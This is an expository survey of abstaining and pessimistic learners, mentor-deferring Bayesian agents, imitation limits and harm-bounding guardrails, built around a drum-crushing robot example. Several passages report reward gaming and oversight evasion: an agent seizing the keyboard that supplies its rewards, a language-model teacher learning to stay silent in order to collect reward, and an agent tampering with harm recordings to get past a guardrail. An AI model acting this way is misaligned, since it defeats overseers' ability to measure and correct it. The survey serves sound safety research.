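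Li and colleagues report the same problem for conjunctions, rules of the form "harmless if all of these conditions hold". With n features, a mistake-bound learner makes at most n + 1 mistakes, while a KWIK learner may need to output ⊥ on the order of 2^(n/2) times. Suppose 40 features are arranged in 20 pairs, and a drum is harmless only if it has one particular feature from each pair. There are 2²⁰ candidate rules. If the opponent presents only drums with exactly one feature from each pair, each rule classifies exactly one kind of drum as harmless. Each "no" from the supervisor then eliminates only one candidate, so the robot may again need to ask 1,048,575 questions, whereas the mistake-bound learner makes at most 41 mistakes.

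With a cut-off on a continuous gauge, there is no limit on how many times the learner may have to say "I don't know", because the opponent can always present a reading between the highest one known to be safe and the lowest one known to be dangerous.

Sayedi and colleagues show how much allowing a few mistakes can reduce the number of ⊥s. With one mistake allowed, the learner counts the hypotheses in the version space that predict yes and those that predict no. If the minority has fewer than √|H| members, the learner gives the majority's answer, and otherwise it outputs ⊥. Before the first mistake, every ⊥ removes at least √|H| hypotheses, so the learner outputs ⊥ at most √|H| times. The first mistake leaves fewer than √|H| hypotheses, and plain enumeration then produces fewer than √|H| further ⊥s. The total is at most 2√|H|, and adjusting the threshold during learning reduces this to about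 √(2|H|).

They compare this to a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. Someone with one egg must start at the bottom and go up floor by floor, while someone with two can skip floors until the first egg breaks. With k permitted mistakes, the general bound on abstentions is (k + 1)|H|^(1/(k+1)). For a million hypotheses, enumeration without mistakes may abstain 999,999 times. One permitted mistake reduces this to about 1,414, two reduce it to 300 and five to 60. A learner that may make 20 mistakes can follow the majority every time and never abstain.

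Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, found the exact optimum for any class with noise-free yes/no labels. They represent the opponent's strategy as a tree of inputs and measure how many mistakes and abstentions it can force from a learner allowed at most k mistakes. For a class of n cut-offs and k = 0, the optimum is n − 1 abstentions, so no algorithm can improve on enumeration in that case.

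A depot may be able to tolerate some kinds of mistakes but not others. Sayedi and colleagues also give an algorithm for rules of the form "dangerous if any of these features is present". If a drum has a feature known to be dangerous, the robot refuses to crush it, and if all its features are known to be harmless, the robot crushes it. Otherwise, the robot asks if exactly one feature is of unknown significance, and assumes the drum is dangerous if there are two or more. With 40 features, it makes at most 20 mistakes, all of them refusals to crush harmless drums, and its mistakes and questions together never exceed 40. KWIK can require exponentially many questions here largely because it treats such a refusal as no more acceptable than a fire. This version of the problem assumes that the true label arrives after every round, so a supervisor has to label the drums the robot refuses.

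### When the true rule is missing

The correctness proof for enumeration uses realizability in one step. When the hypotheses in the version space agree, their answer is guaranteed to be correct only if the true rule is among them, which requires it to have been in H from the start. The proof of the limit on questions doesn't use realizability, since two hypotheses that disagree cannot both match a label, whatever rule produced it. So if the true rule is missing from H, the robot may answer wrongly, but it still asks at most |H| − 1 questions.

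For example, suppose the engineers give the robot only three rules: crush everything, crush unless the drum leaks, and crush unless it has a hazard label. The supervisors want it to crush only drums that are neither leaking nor labelled. The first drum leaks but has no label. The rules conflict, so the robot asks, and the answer "don't crush" leaves only the second rule. The next drum is dry and labelled hazardous. The robot follows the remaining rule and crushes it without asking, because no other rule is left to conflict with it. If the drums had arrived in the opposite order, the robot would have kept the third rule and crushed the leaking drum instead.

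The robot will make the same mistake on every dry, labelled drum. A single label for one of them would refute its last rule, but the robot receives labels only after it outputs ⊥, and it no longer does so because it is wrongly certain. The robot with all sixteen rules is in the same position when a reactive drum arrives.

A learner can sometimes detect this problem. Li and colleagues note that if the version space becomes empty, the true rule can't have been in H. Suppose supervisors grade danger from 0 to 2, and the remaining hypotheses predict 0 and 1 for a drum whose grade is 2. The label contradicts them all, so the robot knows that H is inadequate. But if the only labels are "harmless" and "dangerous", a robot following the KWIK protocol can never learn from its own questions that all its rules are wrong. It asks only when its remaining hypotheses disagree, so either label will match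 at least one of them.

The agent can be falsely certain before it has any data. In the route example, a stretch with features (0, 0, 0) has zero predicted cost whatever w is, so the agent is certain that the stretch is free, even if it has a toll that none of the three features records.

Labels that the robot did not ask for would help. If supervisors revealed the true label after every drum, the first wrong crush would contradict the last remaining rule and empty the version space. If they instead inspected a random 1% of the drums that the robot was about to crush, it would crush an average of 99 dangerous ones before an inspection caught one. An empty version space would show that the class is wrong, but not what should replace it.

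In *Online Learning with Abstentions* (2017), Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues study the reverse arrangement, in which the learner sees the label only if it answers. One of their examples is a voice assistant that says it didn't understand and so never learns whether its answer would have been right. An overconfident learner in this setting keeps getting corrections, although each one comes after an error. The learner's guarantee does not need realizability. It has access to K experts, each with its own rules for answering and abstaining. If an abstention has loss c and an error has loss 1, the learner's expected total loss over T rounds exceeds that of the best expert by at most √(2(c² + 1)T log K). For 16 experts, 10,000 rounds and c = 0.1, that is about 237. Like other agnostic guarantees, this one does not protect against errors that the best expert also makes.

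### Answering only when every model agrees

Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016), in *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*, applied the version-space idea to translating natural-language questions into formal database queries. Their system learns from a fixed set of examples and answers only if every mapping that fits them all gives the same translation. If the true mapping is one of the candidates, every answer is correct, even if an opponent chose the inputs. No system with the same candidates could safely answer more questions, because on any other question at least two of the remaining mappings disagree, and either could be right.

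Each mapping assigns a set of database terms to each word, and a question's translation is the sum of the translations of its words. This makes the problem linear, like the route cost problem. From "cities in Ohio", "cities in Iowa" and "area of Iowa", the system can derive "area of Ohio" by subtracting the second example from the first and adding the third. Infinitely many mappings can fit the examples, but the system has to check only two. It takes one from the interior of the set of mappings that fit and picks the other at random from a small ball around the first. If any mappings in that set translate a question differently, these two almost surely do as well.

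Khani and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data, with 120 training examples and 50 test examples, and it made no errors. Incorrect labels did not cause errors either, as long as the method was given an upper limit on how many there were, but more of them led to more abstentions. A least-squares model that used a threshold to decide when to abstain could fall short of 100% precision at every threshold.

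They then tested the method on GeoQuery, a standard set of 880 questions about US geography, with 600 for training and 280 for testing. It correctly identified the database terms for 70% of the test questions and produced the full query for 59%, again without errors. The best system at the time got 91.1% right, but it could not guarantee that any particular answer was correct.

As Khani and colleagues point out, the candidates did not quite contain the truth here, so the perfect precision is encouraging, but the evidence is limited. Zero errors in about 165 full queries is consistent with a true error rate of up to 1.8%, at 95% confidence. The test questions also came from the same collection as the training questions, and an opponent would not limit their questions to that collection.

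Khani and colleagues had already fixed one flaw in the candidate mappings. The word "largest" corresponds to the database term for biggest in "largest city", but to the term for longest in "largest river". If each word had one fixed translation, the system could learn from "largest city", "city" and "river" and then translate "largest river" as the biggest river. Every mapping that fits those examples would agree on this wrong translation. The researchers knew enough English to see that this class of mappings was too small, so they had the system translate pairs of adjacent words instead of single words.

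If the training data had contained both phrases, no single-word mapping would have fitted both, which would have exposed the flaw. But the method deals with noise by removing training examples that don't fit, which is reasonable if the labels are wrong but removes the evidence of the problem if the hypothesis class is wrong.

### Guarantees for a class that is slightly wrong

Li and colleagues ended their paper by asking how to adapt KWIK to targets outside H. For yes/no labels, Zhang and Chaudhuri assume that the true rule differs from some member of H on at most l inputs. This assumption helps only if the learner may make at least l mistakes, because they prove that an opponent can otherwise force any number of abstentions, even if H contains just one hypothesis.

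Any new input could be an exception. If the learner abstains, the opponent makes the label agree with the hypothesis, and nothing has changed. If the learner answers as the hypothesis predicts, the opponent makes the input an exception. A learner allowed only k mistakes, with k < l, can therefore never safely stop abstaining.

When the number of allowed mistakes, k, is at least the number of exceptions, l, the total number of mistakes and abstentions is at most e(k + 1)|H|^(1/(k+1−l)) for a finite class H, where e is about 2.72. With 16 hypotheses and two exceptions, this limit is 130 for a learner that may make two mistakes and 32 for one that may make five. But some of the errors are then unavoidable, and they may fall on important cases.

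For numerical predictions, *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (Szita and Szepesvári, 2011) replaces realizability with approximate realizability, which may make the learner's answers less accurate. A small change to enumeration shows how this can work for a finite class. Suppose some hypothesis is within a known distance D of the truth at every input, and the labels contain no noise. The learner deletes a hypothesis only if its prediction is more than D away from a label, so it never deletes the best one. If the remaining predictions span more than 2D, the learner outputs ⊥. The highest and lowest predictions can't both be within D of the label, so the learner deletes at least one hypothesis, and the old limit of |H| − 1 on the number of ⊥ outputs still holds. If the predictions span 2D or less, the learner answers with the midpoint, which is within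 D of the best hypothesis and therefore within 2D of the truth.

This doesn't help the drum robot, because a yes/no rule that is wrong about any description has a worst-case error of 1, and a yes/no answer that may be off by 1 is useless.

In larger classes, errors also add up when a learner extrapolates. In the route example, the agent derived the cost of one stretch by subtracting one observed cost from another. If real costs can differ from the best linear formula by D, the derived cost can be wrong by 3D, with D from each of the two observations and D from the new stretch. Longer derivations can be worse. Szita and Szepesvári find that learning can be substantially slower than in standard KWIK, even for simple problems. However, an efficient learner in their sense still gives an efficient reinforcement learning algorithm, so exploring agents can use slightly wrong models of their environment.

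The problem can remain even when the best policy in the learner's class earns exactly as much as the expert's. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* gives a lower bound showing that expert advice can lose its advantage in this case.

### Opponents who insert cases

KWIK can need so many abstentions (⊥) because it allows an opponent to choose every case. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) introduced a milder setting in which an opponent can only insert drums among ordinary ones drawn from a fixed distribution. The learner isn't told which drums were inserted. Wrong answers always count against the learner, but abstentions count only on ordinary drums. All labels, including those for inserted drums, follow a rule in the hypothesis class.

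The difficulty now depends on the class's VC dimension d, which is the largest number of inputs that its hypotheses can label in every possible way. For a cut-off on a gauge, d is 1, so a problem that is impossible in KWIK becomes manageable. *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) gives the best results so far. If the learner knows the distribution of ordinary cases, it makes at most d log(1 + T)/log(4/3) mistakes in T rounds and, on average, at most two needless abstentions. For a gauge and 10,000 drums, that is at most 32 mistakes.

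Their learner measures the remaining uncertainty with a number called the potential. It is based on a weighted sum, over k, of the probability that the hypotheses in the version space could still label k random ordinary cases in every possible way. Larger values of k get larger weights. For each new case, the learner computes what the potential would be after a "yes" and after a "no". If both values are large, it abstains. Otherwise it gives the answer with the larger value. If that answer is wrong, the potential drops to the smaller value, which reduces it by a constant factor. The potential starts below (1 + T)^d and never falls below 1, so the number of mistakes is limited.

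Realizability keeps the potential from falling below 1. The k = 0 term equals 1 as long as any hypothesis remains, and the true rule always remains if it is in the class. If it isn't, the labels can eliminate every hypothesis, and the proof no longer bounds the number of mistakes.

Usually the learner doesn't know the distribution. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) addresses this case, and Blanchard and colleagues have since settled the trade-off for opponents who fix their insertions in advance. For any 0 ≤ α < 1, a learner can keep its mistakes to the order of T^α and its needless abstentions to the order of dT^(1−α). For some classes, no learner can do better. If the number of mistakes must stay bounded however long the robot works, needless abstentions on such classes must grow almost as fast as the number of drums. Blanchard and colleagues motivate the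 setting with a processor that guesses which way a program will branch, where a wrong guess only wastes time.

When the learner sees every label, their method needs ordinary cases to be exchangeable, but not independent draws, so an opponent could choose all the ordinary drums, provided they arrive in random order. Exchangeability limits the average number of needless abstentions. The limit on mistakes depends on realizability and holds for every possible sequence of drums. If the right rule is missing from the class, the limit on mistakes no longer holds, even if the ordinary drums are exchangeable.

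## Bayesian agents that plan for the worst and defer to a mentor

A KWIK learner predicts one label at a time, but an agent that acts for years must also consider the long-term effects of its actions. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent that spreads probability over complete models of the world, chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across the plausible ones, and sometimes lets a mentor act instead. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause a given kind of event, even if its designers never thought of it. The agent is practical only with a very simple class of models, so the theorems describe what it would achieve with almost unlimited computing power.

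### How the agent chooses

A world model ν gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward, given the whole history and the agent's next action. The laws it describes can change over time, and mistakes can be permanent. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Two models can differ in their predictions about what the supervisors reward as well as about what drums do.

The agent starts with a prior weight w(ν) on each model in a class M, which may be infinite as long as one can number its members 1, 2, 3 and so on. After every step, it multiplies each weight by the probability that the model gave to what happened, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. It ranks the models by weight and takes them from the top until they hold more than a share β of the total. These models form the top set. The agent then picks the policy

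π^β = argmax over π of (min over ν in the top set of V_ν(π)),

where V_ν(π) is the reward that policy π can expect in model ν, with later rewards counting less and the total scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

Suppose the depot's robot is choosing between fast and careful crushing, and four models remain.

| World model | Weight | Value of fast crushing | Value of careful crushing |
|---|---|---|---|
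| A: dry drums are always safe | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| B: dry drums sometimes jam the crusher | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| C: dry drums sometimes catch fire | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| D: rewards stop, whatever the robot does | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

An ordinary Bayesian agent averages over all four models and prefers fast crushing, by 0.75 to 0.56. A pessimistic agent with β = 0.8 considers only models A and B, and it also crushes fast. With β = 0.9, it also considers model C. The worst value of fast crushing falls to 0.1, so the robot works carefully. With β = 0.99, it considers model D too, every policy has a worst value of 0, and the robot defers to its mentor.

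The agent also defers at random in other situations. It has a second set of weights, over a class P of policies that the mentor might follow, and updates them only when the mentor acts. At each step it samples one world model and one mentor policy in proportion to their weights, and computes the value X of that policy in that model. It defers if X > Y + Z, where Y is the worst-case value of its own best policy and Z is random. For example, if Z is uniform between 0 and 2, X is 0.7 and Y is 0.5, the chance of deferring is 10%.

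### Doing as well as the mentor

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's policy eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring tends to zero. Over time, the models in the top set come to agree with the true world about the results of whatever the agent keeps doing. Suppose, for contradiction, that the value of the mentor's policy stayed clearly higher than that of the agent's. The agent would then keep deferring and see where the mentor's actions lead, so the top set would come to agree about those results too. The worst-case value of copying the mentor would then exceed that of the agent's own policy, which is impossible because the agent always picks the policy with the highest worst-case value.

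Both results describe behavior in the limit and don't bound how long it takes to get there. An agent that deferred with probability 1/t at step t would satisfy the second result but never stop deferring to its mentor.

Pessimism also does not make the agent imitate its mentor exactly. In one example, choosing heads gives a reward of 1, choosing tails gives 1/2, and the mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin. However large β is, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, so a statistical test can eventually distinguish it from the mentor.

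### Events without a precedent

Let E be some event that has never happened, such as crushing a drum hotter than 60°C, for a robot with a thermometer. The safety theorem covers the agent's whole lifetime. The probability that E never happens for the first time, except through an action the mentor chose, is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c_E w(μ)).

Here μ is the true world and w(μ) is its prior weight. The proof uses a second world model, μ_E, which is identical to μ until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. The constant c_E is the prior weight of μ_E divided by that of μ, so c_E w(μ) is the prior weight of μ_E.

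1. Until E happens, μ and μ_E make identical predictions, so no observation can favour one over the other. The weight of μ_E stays at c_E times the weight of μ.
2. The weight of μ rarely falls far. If 1 divided by that weight were a share price, nobody could expect to profit by buying the share, because on average it does not rise. It follows that the chance of the price ever reaching k times its starting value is at most 1/k.
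3. The top set leaves out less than 1 − β of the total weight. As long as μ_E weighs at least 1 − β, the top set must include it.
4. In μ_E, any policy whose next action causes E earns zero from then on, so its worst-case value is zero. Either another policy has a positive worst-case value, and the agent prefers that one, or no policy has, and the agent defers.

Suppose w(μ) = 0.01 and c_E = 0.001, so μ_E starts with a weight of 0.00001. To keep the risk of failure at 5% or less, 1 − β can be at most 0.05 × 0.00001 = 5 × 10⁻⁷. Then μ_E stays in the top set even if it loses 95% of its weight, and the chance of such a twentyfold fall is at most 1 in 20. The same 5% covers every event with a c_E of 0.001 or more, because any of them can fail only if the weight of μ itself falls too far.

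However, a c_E of 0.001 is generous. Under a prior that halves a model's weight for every extra bit in its program, it corresponds to describing E in about ten bits. If the description takes 100 bits, 1 − β has to be about 4 × 10⁻³⁴. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, then using the resulting weights as the new prior. If this raised w(μ) to 0.5, the limit on 1 − β in the first example would rise to 2.5 × 10⁻⁵.

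The model μ_E is usually false, since few new events end all reward. The agent avoids E only because it has no evidence that E is harmless, so it also avoids harmless new events, such as the first drum painted yellow, and the mentor has to set the precedents. Once a supervisor has crushed a drum hotter than 60°C, the theorem no longer rules out the robot crushing other drums that hot.

Cohen and Hutter also apply pessimism to the risk that an agent will tamper with its own reward. In their example, someone types the agent's rewards on a keyboard. One world model equates reward with whatever is typed, and another equates it with the operators' satisfaction. An ordinary Bayesian agent has a reason to seize the keyboard once, to find out which model is right. A pessimistic agent with both models in its top set does not, because seizing the keyboard has little value in the second model. They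 present this argument as informal and write that the worry about tampering deserves more weight than the reassurance from pessimism.

### What the classes must contain

These results rest on three membership assumptions:

- The true world μ is in M.
- The mentor's policy is in P.
- The modified world μ_E is in M.

The results about reward and deferring use the first two, and the theorem about unprecedented events uses the first and third. The third doesn't follow from the first, since a class could contain μ and no modified copies of it. Cohen and Hutter secure it by letting M contain every world model that a program can compute within certain limits on time and memory, such as all those that run in polynomial time. A program for μ_E runs μ and checks at each step whether E has happened. If that check is cheap enough, the combined program stays within the limits. (Whether an even larger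 class, of all computable worlds, would make the first assumption harmless is a question for a later section.)

The theorem holds for every event E for which a program can decide, from the history and the next action, whether the action brings E about. Designers don't need to write E down or recognise it when it happens. The depot's robot cannot tell a reactive drum from an ordinary dry one until it crushes the drum, so the theorem does not cover "crushing a reactive drum". It does cover "crushing a dry drum", but that event has had a precedent since the first day.

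A variation on the proof shows how much depends on the third assumption. Suppose every model in M, true or not, has a modified twin that gives zero reward after E and has at least a fraction c of the original's prior weight. A prior over programs based on their length can provide this, because the check for E adds the same number of bits to each program. Until E happens, each twin's weight relative to its original stays the same, so the models that give zero reward after E always hold at least c/(1 + c) of the total weight. If 1 − β is no larger than that, the top set must include at least one of them, and the agent avoids E or defers. This argument does not use μ. For c = 0.001, a β of 0.9991 is enough, and the guarantee no longer has a 5% exception.

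Protection against unprecedented events can therefore hold even if the agent's model class lacks the true world, but only if the class contains the modified worlds. The agent's other guarantees require the true world to be in the class.

### Updating when the truth is absent

If μ is in the top set, the worst-case value of a policy is never higher than its true value, because μ is one of the models over which the agent takes the minimum. This inequality justifies planning for the worst over the top set. If μ is missing, every model in the set may overestimate the same policy's value, so the worst-case value can be higher than the true value.

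A result that goes back to Robert Berk's work in 1966 describes what happens when all the models are wrong and the data are independent draws from one distribution. Under suitable conditions, updating moves the weight to the models with the smallest relative entropy from the truth, which assign the highest probability to the data on average. But this average counts each observation by how often it occurs, regardless of how much is at stake.

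Suppose two wrong models start with equal weight. Model F predicts everyday humidity readings slightly better but predicts that all dry drums are safe. Model G correctly predicts that some of them can burn. If G's log-probability for each drum's readings is lower by 0.001 on average, G's relative weight falls below 5 × 10⁻⁷ after about 14,500 drums without a fire. The top set then drops G, the only model that predicts the danger, even at the strict setting of β from the earlier calculation. If the true model were in the class, no rival could steadily beat it, because no other model has a better expected log-probability.

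When two wrong models are equally good, their weights may never settle. Suppose half of a supplier's drums leak, but the robot's only models say that a quarter leak or that three quarters do. Each leaking drum multiplies the odds by 3 in favour of the second model, and each sound drum multiplies them by 3 in favour of the first. The odds therefore depend only on the difference between the two counts, which follows a random walk. A difference of 14, which is common after 200 drums, gives odds of nearly five million to one and removes the less likely model from the top set. Later the other model becomes more likely, and the two keep switching places forever. At most times the robot is almost certain of a figure that is badly wrong.

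Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found that Bayesian updating can also shift weight away from a good model. They fitted polynomials to simulated data in which the true average of y was zero for every x. In about half the cases, x was random and y was zero plus noise. In the others, x and y were both exactly zero. All the models assumed the same amount of noise everywhere, so none was true, but one of the simplest had the correct average and a substantial prior weight. As data accumulated, the weight still moved to increasingly complex polynomials, and predictions were poor. The noiseless points caused the problem, since standard updating performed very well without them.

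Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy raises each model's likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1, so that the data count for less. At η = 1 this is ordinary updating, and at η = 0 the weights never change. In an example with 100 data points, their method for choosing η from the data picked about 0.4 and predicted much better than ordinary updating. For a pessimistic agent, a smaller η would also slow the rate at which models leave the top set. In the example with models F and G, an η of 0.4 would delay G's exclusion from about 14,500 drums to about 36,000, but would not prevent it. Grünwald and van Ommen caution that further study is needed to determine whether real data cause the same problem.

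### A grain of truth

The MIRI talk suggested a looser assumption, the "grain of truth" condition, which Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer introduced in 1993 for repeated games. It requires each player to give positive prior probability to the strategies the others actually use. If all players also respond optimally to their beliefs, their play approaches an equilibrium, in which nobody can gain much by changing only their own strategy.

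The grain-of-truth condition is hard to satisfy because the other players are reasoning too. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein's *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) illustrates this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player believes that the other cooperates until some fixed round, or until someone defects, and defects from then on. The best response to any such belief is another strategy of the same kind, so the players' beliefs can all be right. Adding tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, to this class of strategies removes the grain of truth, because the best response is no longer in the class. The same difficulty arises for a depot robot if its supervisors, or other robots, adjust their behaviour to what they expect it to do.

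Their solution uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers whether a program, which may itself consult the oracle, will output 1 with a probability above some number p. To avoid paradoxes, the oracle may answer at random when the probability is exactly p. With such an oracle, they construct a class that contains every computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs over the class. Ordinary computers can approximate the oracle, but there is no way to tell how close the approximation is at any given point. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, report that the 2016 paper did not fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they complete the solution.

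Wyeth and colleagues distinguish two strengths of the condition. In the weak version, the agent's overall beliefs give positive probability to everything that can really happen. In the strong version, the true environment itself has a positive weight w, so the agent gives every possible sequence of events at least w times its true probability. This bound matches the condition in the MIRI talk, with k = 1/w. Cohen and Hutter's proof needs the strong version because it tracks the weight of one particular model, μ.

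Even a grain of truth does not guarantee good behaviour. Leike and colleagues point out that when one wrong action can cause a permanent loss, a Bayesian agent avoids actions it believes to be dangerous, so it may never discover that they are safe. Agents that explore at random eventually learn to act optimally, but Cohen and Hutter note that such learning rules out safe behaviour. A mentor offers a way round this conflict between learning and safety, since the agent can learn from risks it did not choose to take.

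### Delegating to an advisor who avoids traps

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives explicit rates, whereas Cohen and Hutter give only limits. If one of two buttons gives a reward each time and the other leads to a state with no reward ever again, an agent that doesn't know which is which cannot find out safely, so no algorithm does well in both possible worlds. Kosoy lets the agent delegate any action to an advisor, and assumes that the advisor never enters a trap and takes a best long-term action with probability above some ε.

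The agent has N hypotheses, each of which pairs a law for how the world changes with a policy for the advisor. It discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η. It samples one of the remaining hypotheses according to their probabilities and follows the best policy for it over a fixed number of steps. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action in the current state under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe, because the advisor avoids traps. Otherwise, the agent delegates to the advisor.

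If the agent plans over a horizon of about H steps, the share of the possible reward it loses shrinks like H^(−1/4), and the number of delegations grows like H^(1/4). A horizon 10,000 times as long cuts the loss to a tenth and multiplies the delegations by ten. But both bounds also grow at least as fast as N^1.5, so large classes need extremely long horizons.

The membership assumption is that one of the N pairs consists of the true law and the advisor's true policy. If this pair starts with probability 1/N, the share-price argument limits the chance of ever discarding it to ηN, and a term of this size appears in Kosoy's bound. If the true pair is missing, the surviving hypotheses can all wrongly imply that the advisor might crush a certain drum, and the agent will then crush it without asking.

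All the hypotheses also share one known reward function. The agent learns how the world works and how the advisor behaves, but it cannot be uncertain about what people want. It also needs a much better advisor than Cohen and Hutter's agent does, since that agent's mentor may be unskilled as long as the mentor's policy is in P.

### Imitating the mentor

An agent that only copies its mentor needs no model of the world. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) make no assumption about the environment. Their only realizability assumption is that the demonstrator's policy belongs to the imitator's class of candidate policies.

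The imitator ranks these candidates by weight and includes a candidate in its top set if that candidate's weight is at least α times the combined weight of the candidate and all those ranked above it. The probability that the imitator takes an action is the lowest that any candidate in the top set gives that action. It asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability. If the top set contains two candidates, one that crushes a drum with probability 0.7 and sets it aside with probability 0.3, and one that does each with probability 0.5, the imitator crushes the drum with probability 0.5, sets it aside with probability 0.3 and asks with probability 0.2.

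If the demonstrator's policy has prior weight w, it stays in the top set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. While it is there, the imitator never takes an action on its own with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. The cubed probability of asking, summed over all time, has an expected value of at most |A|(24/w + 12)/α³, where |A| is the number of possible actions. Asking therefore becomes rare, but the bound is about 4 × 10¹³ even with only two actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.0005.

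In a simulation, the imitator needed far fewer questions. It worked for a travel agency with three demanding clients and considered 3¹² = 531,441 candidate policies for how the human agent chose their restaurants. Over 32,768 time steps, it asked an average of 487 times, or for about 4% of the clients' requests. No client left in any of the 20 runs. However, the human's true policy was always among the candidates.

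A further theorem shows that a bad event that would be very unlikely with the demonstrator in charge throughout is also unlikely with the imitator. The forum post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* explains that the limit is taken over successively less likely events, not over time. The bound tightens slowly. When the demonstrator's probability of a disaster is extremely small, squaring it makes the bound on the imitator's probability only about eight times smaller.

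Cohen and colleagues concede that realizability is infeasible in many realistic settings, because a computational model of a person will never match the person exactly. They think it plausible that the imitator would still avoid bad events if the best approximation in the class did so, but don't prove it.

Commenters on abramdemski's *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021) debated the same point. Cohen stressed that the guarantee covers all times together, so the risk of losing the truth from the top set does not build up over time. When told that no realistic hypothesis has all the answers, Cohen replied that there would still be a best realistic and benign one. abramdemski answered that this assumes realizability again, since without it hypotheses can alternate at the top forever, as in the example with the leaking drums. Cohen is right about the risk if realizability holds. But abramdemski's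 objection to relying on the best realistic hypothesis stands, because the bound depends on the weight of the true policy and does not give the same protection to a good approximation.

### Why an ordinary Bayesian imitator is not enough

Developers of language models commonly use an imitator as a safety limit. They train a model to predict human text, then train it further to earn reward, with a penalty for straying from the original predictions. They usually measure straying by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p‖q), the average of log(p/q) over outcomes drawn from p. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this limit can fail.

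One reason is that an agent can be close to the imitator in KL divergence and still far from the supervisor. Suppose the supervisor never presses a certain button, while the imitator and the agent each press it 1% of the time and are otherwise identical. Then KL(supervisor‖imitator) is about 0.01 and KL(agent‖imitator) is zero, but KL(agent‖supervisor) is infinite.

Their main theorem shows that the problem is worse in new situations. For each model of the person, a Bayesian imitator's model class, if rich enough, also contains a modified version that behaves identically until some simple event E and then maximises the agent's reward. Until E happens, no data can distinguish the modified model from the original. After E, the agent can adopt the reward-maximising behaviour while adding only a small, fixed amount to the divergence, even if no person would ever act that way. That amount depends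 on how short a program can describe E and the reward, and doesn't grow with the amount of training data. With more data, fewer simple events remain unprecedented, but their number falls extremely slowly.

Modified copies of this kind protect the pessimistic agent, which avoids any action that goes badly in at least one model in its top set. But they undermine the ordinary imitator as a safety limit, because it permits, to some extent, anything that any of its models might do.

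Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument by training Mixtral, an open language model, to play a teacher that earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. Even with the total divergence over a conversation limited to 20, the trained teacher learned to say nothing, because the student's replies were then empty, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With a limit of 10, it said nothing part of the time. A judge model preferred the original teacher to the 20-limit version in 89% of comparisons. The theorem's practical relevance depends on reward-maximising policies being simple in general, which the experiment did not test.

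Cohen and colleagues instead propose measuring divergence from the pessimistic imitator of 2021. If the person's true policy is in the top set, this imitator gives each action at most the probability that the person would. Any limit on divergence from the imitator is then at least as strict as the same limit on divergence from the person, and the agent cannot take an action that the person would never take. The proof requires the true distribution to be in the model class. Without it, if every remaining model gives the button a 1% chance of being pressed, the agent may press it even if the person never would. Cohen and colleagues also had no practical way to build such an imitator. They mention approximating the top set with several trained models, but hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless a strong argument shows that those models cover all the relevant possibilities.

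### Bounding the probability of harm

A pessimistic top set can also be used to check another agent's actions. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a guardrail that blocks an action if any plausible theory of the world gives it too high a probability of harm. They compare this to a committee in which one unknown member has the right theory. A majority vote can go wrong, but the committee's highest estimate of the probability of harm is always at least as high as that member's.

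They prove two main bounds on the probability of harm. The first assumes that the data are independent draws from one distribution. After enough data, the true probability of harm is no higher than the estimate from the theory with the largest product of weight and predicted harm, so the guardrail can rely on that theory alone. The proof does not show how much data is enough. The second bound does not need this assumption and uses the top set from the 2021 imitator. It holds at all times with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory.

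Both require that weight to be above zero. Bengio and colleagues note that if the true theory is absent, their convergence result for independent data can use the theories closest to it in relative entropy instead. But the estimates from those theories need not be upper limits on real harm, because the closest theory may be one like model F, which ignores the drums that burn.

The guardrails were tested on a simulated agent that chose among ten actions and "exploded" if a reward exceeded a threshold. There were 1,024 equally likely theories, one of them true, so a 95% guarantee requires α below about 0.00005. With α near zero, the guardrails blocked almost everything, and the agent rarely exploded but earned little. With α near 1, they blocked little, and explosions were frequent. For large α, they usually underestimated the danger of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.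 The true theory was always a candidate, so the experiment did not test what happens when it is missing.

Bengio and colleagues also consider two theories that define the harm variable H differently. In the first, which is the intended one, H equals 1 when harm has occurred. In the second, H equals 1 when the recording system reports harm. As long as the recordings are accurate, the two theories make the same predictions and keep the same relative weight, so even unlimited data cannot shift weight toward the first. With a small enough α, the top set probably contains both. If tampering with the recordings counts as harm under the first theory, the guardrail can then block the first attempt to tamper. After a recording has failed, the data shift weight toward the second theory.

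This protection holds only if the initial theories include the intended meaning of harm. Bengio and colleagues also consider a complete theory of all the data too large to compute with. They suggest looking for bounds that need only partial explanations, like the cautious stories people tell about what might go wrong. They think this could remove the need to give positive weight to one model that is right about everything.

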